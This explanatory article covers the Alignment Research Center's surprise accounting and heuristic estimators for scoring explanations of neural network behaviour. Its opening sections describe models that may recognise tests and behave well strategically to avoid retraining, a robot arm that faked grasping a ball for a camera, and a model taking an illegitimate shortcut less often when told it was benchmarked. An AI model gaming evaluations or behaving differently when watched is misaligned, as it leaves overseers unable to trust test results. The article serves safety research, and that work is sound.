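# Surprise accounting and heuristic explanations: measuring how much of a neural network's behavior is left unexplained

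## The same good behavior can have different causes

Surprise accounting is a method for scoring explanations of how a neural network behaves. A neural network, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program whose behavior comes from a very large set of numbers that an automatic procedure has adjusted. People can run such a program and record what it does without knowing why it does it, and that record alone is not enough to answer some questions about safety. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group unconnected with ARC Prize and the ARC-AGI benchmarks, developed surprise accounting while looking for ways to tell from a network's internals whether it might behave dangerously in situations that nobody has tried.

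Suppose that a developer puts a new model through a thousand safety tests. In some of them a user asks for help with a crime. In others the model works on a company's computers and has a chance to switch off the software that monitors it, or to hide a mistake. The model behaves well every time. On the benign account of this record, the model pursues what its operators want, and it would act the same way with nobody watching. On the strategic account, the model pursues something else, expects to be tested, and behaves well because a failure would lead the developer to retrain it or keep it out of use. (Words like "pursue" and "want" are shorthand for a claim about the computation, namely which outcomes it steers toward over many situations. Neither account needs the model to have feelings.)

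Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, thinks a model that behaves well for strategic reasons could look better than an ordinary flawed model. His *Returning to ARC* (2026) argues that an AI that simply wanted the widest possible deployment would do whatever it took to look aligned, meaning in line with human intentions, in every evaluation. If training happened to push a capable system toward such a goal, its good test results would reinforce the shift, and further training might make the system smarter without correcting its goal. Christiano also worries about a less ambitious model that seeks reward and learns to avoid the penalty for bad behavior, when its developers hoped it would learn to avoid the behavior itself.

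The thousand passes are evidence against a strategic model only if such a model would sometimes fail. Evidence multiplies the odds between two accounts by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If a strategic model failed one test in a hundred on average, it would pass all thousand only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a clean record would count heavily against it. If it never fails, a clean record is certain under both accounts, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

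Better tests can shrink this gap. In his talk *Heuristic Arguments* (2023), ARC researcher Eric Neyman describes a well-known training failure at OpenAI, in which a robot arm that was supposed to grasp a yellow ball instead learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to grasp the ball. A second camera at another angle would have revealed this. But Neyman doubts that adding cameras or similar checks will always suffice, since a sufficiently advanced AI could learn to exploit any remaining loopholes in the oversight. Overseers would then, almost by assumption, observe the same thing whether the AI had succeeded or had successfully deceived them. He hopes to distinguish the two cases by the computation that produces the behavior, which probably differs between them.

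### What there is to look at inside a network

A network processes its input in layers. The simplest kind of layer turns a list of numbers *a* into a new list, *a′* = φ(*Wa* + *b*), where *W* is a table of numbers, *b* is a list of numbers, and φ is a simple function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. The entries of *W* and *b* are the **weights**, which stay the same from one input to the next. The lists *a* and *a′* are the **activations**, which the network computes afresh for each input. Language models use more elaborate layers, but they also have weights and activations.

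Training sets a network's weights. It starts from random values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, scores the outputs, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. Because the score depends on the outputs, two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples score the same, even if they compute those outputs in very different ways. A benign model and a strategic one could therefore both finish training with perfect scores.

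An **input distribution** is a set of possible inputs and how often each occurs. **Sampling** means drawing inputs from a distribution, running the network on them, and counting the results. Nearly all testing works this way, but it can miss rare behavior. If a model does something harmful on one input in a million, 10,000 random draws will miss it 99% of the time. A sample also describes only the distribution it came from. Safety tests and customers' requests come from different distributions, and if something in the inputs distinguishes the tests from the requests, a model can behave perfectly on the tests and differently on the requests.

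**Mechanistic interpretability** is the attempt to work out, from a network's weights and activations, the steps by which it gets from input to output. The field is a long way from complete accounts of large models. Christiano gives the example of GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, which solves randomly generated math problems at a high rate when tested, but nobody can derive that rate from an analysis of how the model works.

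### Models can often tell a test from real use

The strategic account depends on models being able to recognize tests. The best direct measurement of this ability comes from Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*. They showed twelve language models 746 transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked a few closed questions, such as whether the exchange seemed intended for a real-world purpose or for assessment, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They then computed each model's AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The twelve models ranged from 0.76 (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6), and among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI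 and Google, the newest in each family did best.

These figures come from asking the models directly. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, but that assumes the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. Their transcripts of real use came from public collections that probably differ from any one company's traffic.

Unprompted recognition is harder to measure. Developers usually count how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, but that count can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked afterward, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility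 of a test unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The newer model would have seemed less aware of tests to someone who read only its written reasoning.

A model's activations contain some information that its text leaves out. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) recorded activations on sixteen pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences into a single direction. At each model's best layer, this direction separated ordinary user prompts from benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models studied. Yet a second model, acting as judge, found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs.

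A few probes of this kind do not settle which account is right. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged that a prompt was a test, without discussing tests in its reasoning. The sign gave them an approximate true label for each prompt. They checked whether three families of interpretability methods, including ten probes of roughly this sort, could predict the sign from activations recorded before the model printed it. None did so reliably.

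A model can recognize a test without behaving better because of it, and the evidence that recognition improves behavior is mixed. The result closest to the strategic account comes from a small experiment. The LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and the chart covers one environment with a very blunt cue.

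A larger study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), points to a different conclusion. It compared six models in an OpenAI safety test with the same models in similar situations from real use, and all six did worse in the test. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's news report *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong objective lowered it. So either the models were not trying to look good to the evaluators, or they were trying and often misjudged what the evaluators wanted. The test cases also matched the real ones only approximately. Still, the experiment shows that a model's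 guess about a test's purpose can change its behavior in the test, which must be true if the strategic account is right.

Anthropic has reported similar evidence for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Reviewers with interpretability tools linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether that awareness made the behavior better or worse, or by how much.

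None of these studies found a model with a concealed long-term goal, but they make it hard to dismiss the possibility that a model with a clean test record behaved well partly because it was being tested.

### Surprise in bits

Information theory provides a unit for measuring this amount. The **surprise** of an event with probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*), measured in **bits**. An event that is certain to happen has 0 bits of surprise. A fair coin lands heads with probability ½, so heads has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. The probabilities of independent events multiply, so their logarithms add, and ten heads in a row have 10 bits of surprise.

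Even a likely event carries a little surprise, and the surprise adds up. An event of probability 0.99 has a surprise of log₂(1/0.99), about 0.0145 bits. If it happens 1,000 times out of 1,000, the total surprise is about 14.5 bits. This matches the earlier figure of one in 23,000, since 2 to the power 14.5 is roughly 23,000.

Surprise is useful for grading explanations because it depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose each of the thousand safety tests has two outcomes, good and bad. An observer who knows nothing about the model and treats every test as a coin flip finds the perfect record 1,000 bits surprising. Now suppose an explanation based on the model's benign goal implies that the model behaves well in each test with probability 0.99. Given this explanation, the record is only 14.5 bits surprising. The explanation accounts for almost all of the behavior, but some surprise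 remains because it led the observer to expect about ten failures and there were none.

That remainder may be insignificant, either because the model was lucky or because the explanation was a bit rough and the benign goal is more reliable than 0.99. Or another part of the network, such as one that responds to signs of a test, may have produced good behavior in the cases where the benign goal would have failed. This example raises two questions that ARC's proposal bears on, namely how much of a behavior an explanation accounts for, and whether the rest is noise or a sign of another mechanism.

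ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes measuring how much of a behavior is unexplained as the sum of the surprise that remains in the behavior once the explanation is known and the surprise in the explanation itself. Including the second term prevents an explanation from scoring well if it is as complicated as the thing it explains. It is harder to tell whether the leftover bits of surprise can reveal a second mechanism, and much of ARC's interest in the score depends on this. The explanations ARC has in mind are calculations rather than descriptions in words. They estimate what a network will do from its structure, and they can be revised when someone points out more of that structure.

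## Heuristic explanations: estimates that assume independence by default

A proof that a model never takes some harmful action would cover every input, including untested ones, and would hold whether or not the model can recognize a test. ARC funded a study of the limits of such proofs on a very small network, and the results form a large part of its case for seeking alternatives to proof.

### Proving that a small network works

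In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model started from a different random initialization. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

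They then worked out how the models did it. In a step called attention, a transformer assigns a weight to each item in its input and draws information from the items in proportion to their weights. In these models the weight grew about 3.4-fold with each step up in the number's size, so the largest number usually received most of the weight. The rest of the network copied the heavily weighted number to the output.

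The researchers wanted to turn this understanding into a proven minimum for the accuracy. The simplest proof runs the model on every input, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92%. A second proof, which they call cubic, takes about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and guarantees 95.3%. It checks only certain simple inputs with at most three distinct numbers, because a transformer of this type that answers those correctly must also answer correctly on the inputs that combine them. The shortest proofs take about 2²¹ operations and use the full explanation of how the model works. One of them guarantees 70.2%, and some others of similar length guarantee almost nothing.

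Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for models whose weights matched the interpretation more closely. A short proof with a tight guarantee therefore seems to indicate a good explanation.

Shorter proofs give looser bounds because of the errors they have to allow for. A short proof replaces parts of the network with simpler approximations, each of which leaves a small error, and it has to limit the combined effect of these errors. Gross and colleagues had no account of how the errors combine, so they had to assume the worst case. Slides on the project from the Topos Institute (2024) give an example of this. In one table of errors, the largest gap between two entries in the same row was about 1.8, but bounding the table's factors one by one gave a limit of about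 97.

ARC expects proofs about large networks to fail for this reason, since many more errors could combine in them. In its example from image recognition, a neuron that responds to curves feeds a later neuron that also responds to curves. To prove that the later neuron will respond, one has to show that no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers who study these networks assume that no canceling neuron exists until someone finds one.

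A result from one tiny network doesn't rule out proofs about large ones, and better techniques might tighten the bounds. But Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors don't build up from layer to layer. They suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates of what typically happens.

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, makes such an estimate for the same model. According to ARC, the method roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them, and the estimates come much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees do. ARC's post gives no figures for this comparison. Wu also estimates a slightly different quantity, the average probability the model places on the right answer when all the input numbers are different, so the results would not be exactly comparable to the 95.3%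 and 70.2% guarantees. A good estimate for one highly accurate model is also limited evidence. A harder test would be to damage the model and check whether the estimate falls by the right amount.

### The presumption of independence

ARC's alternative to proof is to assume that the parts of a network don't interact in unexpected ways until someone points out that they do. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the procedure this would need, called a **heuristic estimator**. It is an efficient program that takes a precisely defined quantity X and one or more arguments, and returns a best guess, written G(X|π) for an argument π. (In this notation, π is a label, not the number 3.14159….) Unlike a proof checker, which needs a complete proof before it returns a verdict, a heuristic estimator always returns a number, which can change with each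 new argument.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give a simple example. Let X be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information about the digits, each one's expected value is 4.5, the average of 0 through 9, so the estimate of X is 20 × 4.5 = 90. Calculating that the digit for √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and calculating that the digit for √102 is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty calculations, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

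This example needs a default only for each digit separately. In a network, quantities multiply and feed into one another, so the estimator also needs a default for how two quantities relate. Under the **presumption of independence**, the estimate of E[XY], the average of XY, is E[X] × E[Y] until someone points out a connection between X and Y.

Mathematicians have long used this rule informally, for instance to estimate how many pairs of primes below N differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/ln²N, so there should be about N/ln²N pairs.

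But these events are related. Primes above 2 are odd, and if x is odd then so is x + 2. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, while x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. The probability that neither of two unrelated numbers is a multiple of 3 is (2/3)² = 4/9. For x and x + 2, the probability is only 1/3, because x must leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the correction factor is (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. The same reasoning gives 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and the factors approach 1 for larger primes. Their running product goes 2, 1.5, 1.41, 1.37 and settles at about 1.32.

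These corrections make the estimate much better. Adding up the default probability 1/ln²x for every x up to one million gives about 6,250 pairs. Multiplying by 1.32 gives about 8,250, and the actual number is 8,169. But nobody has proved that the formula stays accurate for larger numbers, or even that there are infinitely many pairs.

Such estimates can also be completely wrong. For pairs of primes that differ by 1, the default again gives N/ln²N, which grows without limit. But one of any two neighboring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues give a subtler case in their 2022 paper. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers, the default gives probability 1 that solutions exist, though it predicts only about three for a and b up to a million. There are no solutions, because a known formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large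 solution must come from a smaller one in this way. The absence of small solutions therefore rules out all the rest. A heuristic probability, even a probability of 1, doesn't include the chance that someone will find structure left out of the estimate.

The method also has successes. Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers. Assuming independence by default predicts infinitely many, spread very thinly. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988, and in the smallest solution d is 422,481. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. But they were judging their own arguments, and most of the conjectures remain open.

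### Following an estimate through a network

The simplest hidden connection in a network is between two neurons. In many networks φ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose x follows the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), one neuron computes ReLU(x), and another computes ReLU(−x). Each neuron's average output is 1/√(2π), about 0.399. The default estimate, which treats the neurons as independent, is that their product averages 1/(2π), about 0.159. But the second neuron outputs zero when x is positive and the first outputs zero when x is negative, so the product is always 0. Pointing out that both neurons depend on the same x changes the estimate from 0.159 to 0.

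There are also cases in between. If the inputs to the two neurons are standard normal with correlation ρ, the average product is

[√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ)] / (2π).

With ρ = 0 this gives the default of 1/(2π). With ρ = −1, as in the example, it gives 0, and with ρ = 1, when the inputs are identical, it gives ½.

One can estimate the behavior of a whole network by starting with the distribution of inputs and working forward one layer at a time, keeping a statistical summary of the activations. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues described several ways to do this for circuits that only add and multiply. The same steps apply to the layer from the previous section, *a′* = φ(*Wa* + *b*).

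**Mean propagation** keeps only the average of each activation. It computes the average of *Wa* + *b* exactly, as *W* times the average of *a*, plus *b*. It then applies φ to that average, as if *Wa* + *b* never varied.

**Covariance propagation** also tracks the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair, E[XY] − E[X]E[Y]. If the table Σ holds these numbers for *a*, the table for *Wa* + *b* is *W*Σ*W*ᵀ, which is also exact. The function φ is harder to handle, so the method treats its inputs as jointly normal, meaning that they have the bell-curve distribution with those averages and covariances. Formulas like the one above then give the averages and covariances of φ's outputs.

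**Cumulant propagation** extends this to relationships among three or more activations. Cumulants are a family of statistics that starts with the mean and the covariance. The third cumulant is the part of a three-way average that the means and covariances do not account for:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X].

The method assumes that any cumulant it does not track is zero. For two variables, this is the presumption of independence. Covariance propagation makes the same assumption about cumulants above the second, because it treats variables as jointly normal, and jointly normal variables have no nonzero cumulants beyond the second.

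A tiny network shows what each refinement adds. Its first layer has two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Its second layer has one neuron, which adds the two activations, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. The activations sum to |x|, so the output is how far x is outside the range from −1 to 1.

Mean propagation fails at the first layer. The average of x is 0, so it estimates both first-layer neurons as 0 and the output as ReLU(−1) = 0. A second estimate uses the correct mean (0.399) and variance (0.341) of each neuron but treats the neurons as independent. The input to the last ReLU then has mean 2 × 0.399 − 1 = −0.202 and variance 2 × 0.341 = 0.682. A normal variable with that mean and variance averages 0.238 after ReLU. Including the covariance of −0.159 between the two neurons lowers the variance to 0.363 and the estimate to 0.153. A final correction uses the third cumulant, because the absolute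 value of a normal variable has a skewed distribution.

| What the estimate tracks | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Means only | 0 |
| Means and variances | 0.238 |
| Means, variances and the covariance | 0.153 |
| The same plus a third-cumulant correction | 0.165 |
| Exact answer | 0.167 |

Large networks have too many cumulants to track them all. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 covariances and 167 million third cumulants. The estimator needs advice about which ones matter, and that advice plays the role of the argument π. Such an explanation is a list of important correlations, and it doesn't have to be expressible in words. Christiano and colleagues say that tracking higher cumulants improved their estimates, but they report no experiments. Measurements came later, when ARC applied the method to wide random networks.

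### When there is no structure to find

Sometimes the default is the best account available. In ARC's example, if we treat the digits of π as random, we expect a tenth of them to be 0. Nobody has proved this or found a reason to expect a different figure.

A stronger example is SHA-256, a widely used hash function that scrambles data into 256 bits by a fixed procedure, with no pattern that anyone can exploit. We can estimate the chance that some 256-bit input makes every output bit 0. If we assume that the inputs to each step are unrelated, each output bit is 0 half the time, and a given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the chance that at least one works is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Sampling is useless here because it would take around 2²⁵⁶ samples to distinguish a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from 2⁻⁵¹². According to Christiano and colleagues, an argument that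 raised the probability for a given input to something like 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in code-breaking.

Parts of a neural network may be like this. In the max-of-four model, the small errors seem not to build up because nothing pushes them in the same direction. A heuristic estimate can assume this, while a proof has to establish it. The weakness is that the estimate treats undiscovered structure as if it didn't exist. If a model had a mechanism that responded only to signs of a test, an estimate that didn't account for it would treat its effects as noise. ARC hopes to deal with this by searching thoroughly for structure, but it is harder to define when a search is thorough enough than when a proof is finished.

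### The search for an exact definition

All of these examples depend on human judgment about which arguments are sensible. To turn the method into mathematics, someone has to say exactly what G is. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear: G(aX + bY|π) = aG(X|π) + bG(Y|π).
- Estimates respect proofs. For any proof that X is at least 0, there is a corresponding argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments are present.
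- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If the arguments give no reason to connect X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of the separate estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, because "irrelevant" and "no reason to connect" have no exact definition. Even so, the list rules out some natural ideas, such as estimating a quantity by the midpoint of its proven bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated to prove anything more about. The products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) also lie between 0 and 1, so each gets an estimate of ½, and the four estimates add up to 2. But the four products always add up to 1, so the estimator isn't linear.

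Cumulant propagation has every property on the list except respect for proofs. Suppose that X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and that X and Y have covariance 0.9, as do Y and Z. If the covariance of X and Z hasn't been calculated, the method assumes it is 0. Its estimate of the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, which is impossible for a square. The natural guess for the missing covariance, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, fixes this case by raising the estimate to 0.42. For relationships among more variables, though, according to the paper, no known repair avoids an exponential increase in computing time. Replacing every negative estimate with 0 would throw away information and break linearity.

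They also could not define the difference between an explanation and a sample. If a circuit outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, that is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1. But the same test would work equally well on a version of the circuit scrambled beyond recognition, so it doesn't explain why the circuit behaves this way. Banning randomness doesn't solve the problem, because a fixed list of random-looking inputs would do just as well. They want estimators that work forward from the circuit's structure, but they leave that idea informal.

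### Misleading arguments

Correct heuristic arguments can make an estimate less accurate, which a correct proof can't do. Suppose X is the sum of 1,000 terms, each 1 or −1 with no apparent pattern. The default estimate is 0, and the true sum is probably within about 60 of that. Someone could calculate only the roughly 500 terms that equal 1 and present each calculation as an argument. These arguments would all be correct, but together they would push the estimate to about 500.

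Letting an opponent choose arguments for the other side doesn't always help. Suppose that a third of the terms equal 2 and the rest equal −1, so that they roughly cancel. If each side presents 200 terms, the estimate is 400 − 200 = 200, because each argument for a high value moves it twice as far. Christiano and colleagues construct an infinite series of this kind in which the true sum is finite but the debate drives the estimate toward infinity. They also describe a quantity that is proven to lie between −1 and 1, but new arguments can still push the estimate from one end to the other forever.

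The authors think these failures are confined to badly behaved quantities, and say that similar failures for arbitrary quantities would put the whole project in question. This matters in practice because ARC hopes to find explanations by automatic optimization, which selects some arguments over others. An optimizer that looked for arguments under which a model seems safe would be cherry-picking in the same way.

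### Errors that an estimator could predict

In 2024 Christiano and colleagues tried to narrow down G with a further requirement: an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. A person who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow should raise it today. Probability theory has an exact version of this idea, the law of iterated expectations. The corresponding property for G, which they call iterated estimation, is

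G(G(X|Π) | Π′) = G(X|Π′),

where Π is a set of arguments and Π′ is a smaller set taken from it. In the example of the square roots, the estimate is 90 before anyone calculates the digit for √101. At that point, the best guess about what the estimate will be afterward should also be 90, though it turns out to be 90.5.

A second property, error orthogonality, requires that the error in the estimate of X have no predictable relationship with any estimate of another quantity that uses the same arguments or fewer. Otherwise, adding some multiple of that other estimate would improve the estimate of X.

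Neither property narrows the choice of G much. A program could satisfy iterated estimation with a special rule that returns its current estimate whenever someone asks about its future one. And since both equations apply G to its own output, they barely constrain its estimates for ordinary problems.

One proposal was therefore to replace the outer G with a true average over many problems. An estimator is **accurate** for a predictor P if, over some distribution of problems, the average of (X − G(X|π)) × P is zero. Suppose that every problem has the form 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal numbers, and that the estimator always answers 3c₂. Its error is 2c₁, which averages zero and is uncorrelated with its answers. But the error is correlated with c₁, so the estimator isn't accurate for c₁, and adding 2c₁ to its answers would make it perfect. An estimator that was accurate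 for many predictors at once would combine many partial arguments correctly. Linear regression can produce such an estimator if its coefficients can be calculated.

The paper tests the idea on two problems. One is to estimate the average product of *n* jointly normal variables with mean 0, a simple version of what happens when a circuit multiplies its activations. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways to divide the variables into pairs. Each term is the product of the covariances of its pairs. Four variables have 3 such pairings, and twenty have about 655 million. The terms for some groups of pairings are easy to add up, and each such partial sum is a natural argument about the total. Combining two partial sums by regression requires knowing how much they overlap. The paper shows that calculating such an estimator exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to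 any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. It gives efficient approximations only under extra assumptions and conjectures that no other accurate estimator would be efficient either.

The other problem concerns the permanent of a square matrix. To calculate it, one takes every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, multiplies the chosen entries and adds up the products. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), this gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Assuming independence gives different estimates depending on which totals are used. The row totals alone give 10.5, the column totals alone give 12, and the total of all the entries gives 12.5.

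Regression can combine these estimates, but the result can be impossible. For 2 × 2 matrices with standard normal entries, regression gives 0.8 × (row + column) − 0.4 × total. If a matrix has a single entry of 1 and the rest are zeros, the row and column estimates are 0 and the total estimate is 0.125. The combined estimate is therefore −0.05, even though a matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent.

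A better combination is row × column / total, which treats the row and column adjustments as independent and multiplies them. It gives 10.08 for the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and 0 for the matrix with a single 1, which is exact. But this estimator isn't accurate, in the paper's sense, over any natural distribution of matrices. Requiring accuracy would rule out a sensible method and force the use of less sensible ones, so the paper rejects accuracy as a definition and leaves open how to state the principle of unpredictable errors correctly.

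The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already shifted most of its effort in 2024 to activation modeling, which means building a statistical model of a network's activations and using it to answer questions about the network. Covariance propagation is a simple form of this. ARC's more recent work often uses the term "mechanistic estimate", which *AlgZoo* defines as an estimate derived deductively from a model's structure rather than from samples. An estimate for a particular network can meet that definition even if nobody ever finds a general G.

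Surprise accounting therefore has no standard procedure for calculating how likely a behavior was, given an explanation. Wu found it confusing to separate G from π for the max-of-k model and treated them as a single object. Anyone who scores an explanation has to build or choose an estimator for the network, and the number of bits depends partly on that choice.

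## Surprise accounting: scoring an explanation in bits

Jacob Hilton, now vice president of research at ARC, published the scoring rule in June 2024:

**total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behavior given the explanation**

Lower totals are better. In the example of the thousand safety tests, the surprise of the behavior given the explanation was 14.5 bits.

The surprise of the explanation counts the coincidences it relies on. Suppose an explanation works only if the network has a particular feature. If the network was equally likely to have the feature or not, relying on it adds 1 bit. If only one network in a thousand has the feature, it adds about 10 bits. Anything that follows from facts already counted adds nothing. For example, once we have established that part of a circuit always outputs TRUE, checking that part on a particular input adds no surprise.

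Hilton compares the two quantities to the length of a proof and the tightness of the bound it proves. In the study of max-of-four transformers, shorter proofs gave looser guarantees, but there was no way to convert between arithmetic operations and percentage points of accuracy. Surprise accounting measures both quantities in bits, so they can be added.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

Hilton's worked example is a circuit that passes TRUE and FALSE values through logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE only if both inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE if at least one input is TRUE, and a NOT gate reverses its single input.

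The circuit has eight inputs. In its top half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine those four results, and one gate combines the last two. The bottom half has the same inputs and layout, with seven gates of its own. A fifteenth gate combines the two halves into the output. Each gate has two incoming wires, which makes 30 in total, and any of them may carry a NOT. The circuit outputs TRUE on all 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, even though its mixture of ANDs, ORs and NOTs looks random.

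**No explanation.** If nobody has explained anything, each output is a coin flip. The explanation costs 0 bits and the behavior costs 256.

**The final gate is an OR.** It could have been an AND, so specifying the gate takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four, so each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75), or about 0.415, bits of surprise, and all 256 carry 106.25 bits. Adding the 1 bit for the gate gives a total of 107.25 bits. This explanation is far from a proof, since it would lead us to expect about 64 FALSE outputs and there are none.

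**The NOTs follow a pattern.** Each wire in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In each of the other seven pairs, including the pair that enters the final gate, either both wires have a NOT or neither does. Describing these 15 pairs adds 15 bits to the explanation, for a total of 16.

The pattern makes the two halves tend to disagree. Take a first-layer gate in the top half with inputs *a* and *b*. Its counterpart receives NOT *a* and NOT *b*. The explanation hasn't yet described the gates, so there are four equally likely combinations:

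- If one gate is an AND and the other is an OR, which covers two of the four combinations, their outputs are always opposite. This is De Morgan's law: NOT (*a* AND *b*) is the same as (NOT *a*) OR (NOT *b*).
- If both are ANDs, they are never both TRUE.
- If both are ORs, they are both TRUE half the time.

On average, both outputs are TRUE with probability 1/8. Independent outputs would both be TRUE with probability 1/4, so the correlation is −0.5. Each later layer halves the correlation, so it is −0.125 between the two inputs to the final gate. The final OR outputs FALSE only when both inputs are FALSE, which happens with probability (1 − 0.125)/4. The probability of TRUE therefore rises from 0.75 to 0.78125, and the surprise of the 256 outputs is 91.17 bits.

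The gates also follow a pattern. Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. This adds 7 bits, one for each pair of gates. De Morgan's law then applies at every gate, so the bottom half always outputs the opposite of the top half. Since the final gate is an OR, the output must be TRUE, and the behavior adds 0 bits.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise of the behavior given it | Total |
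|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Plus the pattern of NOTs | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Plus the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

### Facts that pay off only in combination

The pattern of NOTs takes 15 bits to describe and removes 15.08 bits of surprise, so by itself it gains almost nothing. But the explanation of the gates depends on it. If any wire might carry an unexplained NOT, we can't tell whether the signals reaching the final gate are opposite, even if we know that two gates are of opposite types. Once the NOTs are explained, describing the pattern of gates takes 7 bits and removes the last 91 bits of surprise.

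This is a problem for a search that adds one fact at a time and keeps it only if the total falls immediately. The first matching pair of wires adds 1 bit to the explanation without reducing the remaining surprise, because an unmatched NOT farther along the path could reverse its effect. A matched path from one input to the final gate requires four pairs but saves only 1.92 bits. Even if the search adds the pairs in the best order, the total stays above 107.25 until the fifteenth and last pair lowers it to 107.17. Such a search would stop at "the final gate is an OR" and never reach 23 bits.

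A search that can add two facts at once does much better. Starting from the output, it could add the facts that the two wires into the final gate match and that one of the gates feeding them is an AND and the other an OR. These raise the probability of TRUE to 13/16, adding 2 bits to the explanation and removing 29.6 bits of surprise from the outputs. The search can then work back toward the inputs, adding one or two facts at a time, and the total falls at every step, though sometimes by only a tenth of a bit.

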